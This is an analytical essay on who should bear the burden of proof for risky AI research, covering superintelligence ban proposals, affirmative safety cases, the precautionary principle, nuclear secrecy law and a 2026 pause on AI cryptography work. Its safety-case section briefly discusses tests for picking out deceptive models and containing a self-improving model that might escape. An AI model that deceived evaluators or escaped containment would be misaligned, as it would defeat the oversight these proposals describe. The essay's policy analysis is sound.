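When research is allowed unless someone shows that it is dangerous, a company has a reason not to look for danger, since anything it finds could be used to stop the research. *Taking control* (2023) makes a related criticism of company safety frameworks that rely on testing for dangerous capabilities. It argues that they reverse the proper burden of proof, because development continues until the risk has already appeared. It proposes prohibiting AI development above some level of computing power unless the developer has positive evidence of safety.

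A milder remedy is to require researchers to notify the government and wait before they start. This would suit the self-rewriting team's first experiment, because the team would lose a few weeks at most and the government would learn what researchers are trying. Over several years, the notices would also create a record of harmless and dangerous projects, which nobody has now. But a notice only helps if someone competent reads it before the wait is over. The attestations in American biology go a little further, since the scientist must also declare that her project isn't dangerous.

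### Bans that last until people agree

On 22 October 2025 a group that included Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon called for a ban on superintelligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Their Statement on Superintelligence asks for a prohibition on development that would stay in force until two conditions are met:

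1. "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
2. "strong public buy-in"

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, has collected more than 71,000 signatures for it. In the organisers' polling, 64% of people agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo, according to *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI.

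The first condition sets a very demanding standard of proof, because a large minority of doubtful scientists could keep the ban in place. The second requires consent rather than evidence of safety, and gives the people who would bear the harm a say in whether to accept the risk. No company could meet either condition on its own, however good its evidence, and the signatories don't specify who would decide that scientists agree or that the public consents. The poll suggests that the public would support a ban, but it is weaker evidence of how people would vote once they knew what they would give up under a ban.

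Scher and colleagues suggest more detailed conditions for ending the halt in their draft treaty. Alignment researchers would need a several-year record of solving the problems in their field, and an established consensus that their methods work on superintelligence. There would also have to be strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. They might also end the halt early if they feared that a secret project would build superintelligence first.

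MIRI argues that developers should bear the burden of proof because nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will acquire dangerous abilities, and that governments should therefore set conservative limits. The evidence on experts' forecasts supports the premise. The track-record condition is harder to defend, because Scher and colleagues also expect the toughest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that people couldn't recover from a failure. If they are right, years of success with weaker systems wouldn't prove much about stronger ones. The halt might then continue indefinitely, unless researchers developed a theory that explained why their methods would still work on stronger systems.

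### What a team could show before a system exists

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer might meet the burden of proof. A regulator chooses categories of risk and sets an acceptable level for each. The developer must then make a positive case that its activities keep the risk below that level, rather than just point out that nobody has found a problem. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a loss of control over AI or a major threat from AI-enabled biological weapons, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that society hasn't prepared for. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) divides the work the same way, with governments deciding how much risk is acceptable and developers showing that they are within the limit.

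The developer's argument would take the form of a safety case, which *Safety Cases* (2024) describes as a method of presenting safety evidence that six British industries already use. Wasil and colleagues suggest three kinds of technical evidence for it:

- **Behaviour.** In a "sandwiching" experiment, a novice helps to train a model by giving it feedback. An expert then checks whether the model has learned the task or only learned to give answers that satisfy the novice.
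- **Internal workings.** Testers might give developers 100 models that behave identically on a set of inputs, an unknown number of which are deceptive. The developers have to pick out the deceptive ones by examining what happens inside them.
- **Development.** The developer presents evidence about the training process, ideally a mathematical proof that the resulting system will stay within certain limits.

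They add evidence about the organisation, such as how well it protects its secrets, whether its staff take safety seriously and how it would respond to an emergency.

Most of the behavioural and internal evidence requires a trained model. The self-rewriting team has only a proposal, but it could still offer a good deal of evidence. It could show results from smaller models and explain why they should carry over. It could run the test with 100 models on existing systems to show that its methods for detecting deception work. It could also commit to limits on computing power and network access, name the measurement that would end the experiment, and give somebody outside the team the power to stop it. These commitments concern what the team will do, so a reviewer can check them without predicting what the team will find.

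The team would find it much harder to show that its method is safe in other hands. Isolating its own machines does not limit what a company with a thousand times the computing power can do after reading the paper. A regulator could therefore accept a safety case for the small experiment and require another before the team publishes its method or applies it to a larger model.

The numerical limits are more of a problem. To be 95% confident that something fails less than once in 100,000 trials, testers need about 300,000 trials without a failure, all of them representative of real use. Nuclear regulators ask for comparable figures, and American reactor designers have to show that serious core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate that from the known failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, but nobody has such figures for a new way of training AI. Even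 very low risks add up. If a regulator approved 10,000 independent projects, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be almost 10%.

A clean record is also less reassuring when nobody can explain it. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Hot gas had damaged the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights without causing a disaster. Feynman argued that this didn't guarantee the next flight would be safe unless engineers completely understood the damage. Similarly, ten harmless rounds of self-improvement would be weak evidence that the eleventh would be harmless if the team couldn't explain why the first ten were.

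*Taking control* concedes that "in practice, AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". If that is still true of the most capable systems, a rule that bars developing them until someone shows they are safe is in effect a ban. Some supporters would welcome this, but they should defend it as a ban rather than as a request for evidence. The rule is much less severe for small experiments, because a team can argue fairly convincingly from containment alone that its experiment is safe.

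### The precautionary principle

People who put the burden of proof on developers often appeal to the precautionary principle, which comes mainly from environmental policy. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), for example, argues that developers must establish that their technology is safe for as long as it operates. Because complete proof is unlikely in some areas, the paper recommends precaution against risks to humanity's existence.

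Governments adopted a weak form of the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. A government may still decide that a measure costs too much. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and campaigners wrote in 1998, sets out a stronger form. It requires precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and holds that the activity's proponent, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". The strictest versions of this form bar an activity until somebody proves that it is harmless.

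The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. A country that bans nuclear power to avoid accidents may burn more coal, which also kills people, so the ban needs proof of safety as much as the reactors do. Sunstein thinks the principle seems helpful only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They can imagine a vivid accident more easily than a slow loss, and they mind losing what they have more than missing out on a gain.

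The objection applies to AI. Suppose a company wants its models to do safety research without supervision. Allowing this might speed up dangerous self-improvement, but forbidding it might leave people with no way to control the systems a rival is building, so no one can prove that either choice is safe.

Sunstein still accepted a narrower version of precaution for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, and thought it reasonable to pay extra to avoid irreversible harm. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued that people should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad when they have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could have outcomes they can't accept. He also required the feared outcomes to be realistic, so that nobody could block a project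 by inventing a far-fetched disaster.

These conditions show where people disagree about AI research. Almost everyone can agree that we lack reliable probabilities. Many would not accept that the gains matter little, especially people who expect AI to cure diseases they or their children have. MIRI could reply that a halt would only delay the gains, since research can resume later and nobody can undo an extinction. This reply is strong if extinction is a realistic possibility, though a delay is also irreversible for anyone who dies during it.

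The philosopher Daniel Steel offered another reply in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), arguing that a precaution must pass the same test as the activity it restricts. If a possible catastrophe is enough to justify a ban, the ban itself must not carry a similar possibility. This condition avoids the paralysis Sunstein described when only one option could be catastrophic. It would justify keeping a self-improving model on isolated machines, because nobody has a plausible account of how the isolation could end the world. It helps less with a ban on automated safety research, because supporters and opponents of the ban each have a plausible account of how the other's choice could do so.

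### Nuclear secrecy and the hydrogen bomb article

American nuclear law put the burden on anyone who wanted to share information. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data about designing or making atomic weapons, producing nuclear material and using it to generate energy. This information is secret from the moment somebody produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government, and stays secret until officials release it. Lawyers call this "born secret". Officials did not have to identify a dangerous idea before it spread, because any idea in the category was already secret.

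The doctrine came before a federal court in Wisconsin in 1979, when the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a journalist and activist, had pieced the article together from public sources and interviews, partly to show that the secrecy was keeping citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons.

The American constitution normally puts the burden on the government in such a case. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government hadn't met its heavy burden of justifying a restraint before publication. Robert Warren, the judge in *The Progressive*'s case, decided that the government had met that burden. He doubted that the article would let anyone build a hydrogen bomb at home, but thought it might help a medium-sized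 country build one sooner. He also reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would damage freedom of speech, but wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He ordered the magazine not to publish the article.

The order lasted about six months. Other people worked out much of the same information, and in September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected material on nuclear weapons. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article that autumn.

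Warren's reasoning resembles the decision rule when a miss is assumed to be very harmful. But he seems to have given too little weight to how much harm the order could prevent. If several amateurs could reconstruct the idea, stopping one of them gained only a little time. Nuclear secrecy as a whole may have worked better than this case suggests, because a country also needs enriched uranium or plutonium to build a bomb, and those are hard to make and easier to detect than an idea. By contrast, a team that learns how to train self-improving models can rent the chips it needs.

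### Source code as speech

Export controls on cryptography also required people to get a license before sharing it. In 1996, the court in Bernstein's case held that source code is speech, since programmers use it to explain ideas to one another, and that the licensing system unconstitutionally restrained that speech.

The ruling relied on safeguards the Supreme Court set out in a 1965 film censorship case. A censor may hold back a work only for a short, fixed time, a court must be able to review the decision quickly, and the censor must go to court and prove that the restraint is justified. The export rules let officials delay a licence without a firm deadline and gave Bernstein no proper way to challenge their decisions in court. The main defect was how the rules handled the burden of proof, so the court didn't have to decide whether his program was dangerous.

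The case is a weaker precedent than people sometimes suggest. An appeals panel agreed with Bernstein in 1999, but the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before there was a final decision. In 2000, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that source code is protected speech, but it did not rule out all regulation of code.

Both cases were about sharing code. A rule against a large training run or an unsafe experiment restricts what people do, so an American government would probably find it easier to defend. The government therefore faces its heaviest constitutional burden at publication, which is also when a dangerous method becomes impossible to recall. This gives officials who worry about the self-rewriting method a legal reason to act earlier, when they know less about it.

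### The 2026 request to pause cryptography research

By 2026 American officials wanted to restrict a different kind of cryptography research, in which AI looks for weaknesses in existing codes. At first the companies published such work freely. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. It also describes a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither finding affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already moving to "post-quantum" encryption and researchers could test the new schemes before everyone depended on them.

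*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the US government, and the administration asked the companies to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

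Accounts differ on what the companies did next. A Reuters story, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two anonymous sources who said that all three had paused, Anthropic since October and Google since November. VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) didn't mention a pause in their joint statement on 5 December. They confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly reported them to the government. They were restricting access to the findings, keeping their methods secret, and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. The weaknesses don't affect the official post-quantum standards and, according to the companies, posed no immediate threat to the public.

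Reuters' sources say the NSA is also considering lasting rules. These might require people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and might give the agency the first look at any significant finding. A first look would be a form of notice, though the agency might then classify what it saw. Clearances would be much stricter, because they would bar researchers from the work until the government approved each of them. One source said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work. Reuters couldn't establish whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

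Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, objects to slowing the research, though she supports closer coordination with security agencies and caution about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She argues that people trust a code because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, similarly told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their statement.

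Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought the government was right to decide how encryption research happens and who sees the results. He called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the state has such a strong interest in it.

Goldwasser's argument is strong in this case because the weaknesses exist in the mathematics whether or not anyone looks for them, and because defenders can switch to other encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. Her distinction doesn't fully answer the fear of theft, since an unpublished discovery still has to be guarded. It also applies poorly to self-improving AI, because defenders can replace a flawed cipher, but nobody has a comparable remedy ready for losing control of a model.

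The secrecy makes the request hard to judge. No published test determines which research has to stop, and outsiders don't know what evidence would allow it to resume. VandeHei compares the NSA's wider scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime", although he considers the government's handling of encryption smart and proactive. The request apparently has none of the safeguards that the court required in Bernstein's case, but those safeguards protect people whom the government censors, and companies that agree to a request may never go to court. The companies had also reported their findings voluntarily, and if reporting leads to a halt with no end date, the next company may report less.

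### Who can carry the burden?

Researchers know more about their own plans than any official does, which is a good reason to make them produce the evidence. Without the companies' reports, the NSA might not have known there was anything to pause. But a government may know more about what foreign laboratories are doing and how criminals might use a result. It shouldn't expect a university team to guess these things, and could supply that part of the evidence itself.

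The prospect of profit is another reason to put the burden on companies, because a company that expects to earn billions from a model can afford tests. The same prospect gives it a strong reason to leave unfavourable results out of its safety case, so someone independent needs to check the work. The argument is weaker for people who won't profit. A university group may be unable to afford the evidence that a large company can produce, and a heavy burden on everyone could leave the research to the companies that worry regulators most.

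Outsiders would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe, but they have no say when a company decides to take the risk. That supports defaulting to caution when the possible harm is extreme. But outsiders also lose if a ban stops useful work, and they are unlikely to know what they have lost. The tuberculosis patients who might have benefited from NIH's suspended projects also had no say in the suspension.

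A research team can prove limited claims about safety, such as that its machines have no connection to the internet or that its model fails at every task it would need to do to escape. Developers often object that nobody can prove a negative, and this is true of a claim such as "this method will never contribute to a disaster". A rule that demands such a proof is a ban. The government has a similar difficulty, because the only way to prove that an experiment is dangerous may be to run it. If each side has to prove only what somebody can check, the team can reasonably bear the burden of proof on containment, on its stopping rule and on who will receive the results. The government can reasonably be required to show that a wider ban would work and that less drastic conditions would not be enough.

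When neither side can foresee the consequences, a deadline may matter more than the initial decision about whether to stop the work. A government could halt a project on fairly weak evidence if the halt expired after 90 days unless officials gave reasons to renew it. The burden of proof would return to officials every 90 days, and the researchers could use the time to answer their concerns. NIH's 2025 suspension had no such limit and outlasted the deadline for the policy that was supposed to replace it. Anthropic has lost nearly two months of work to the cryptography pause so far, according to one of Reuters' sources, and nobody has announced when the pause will end.
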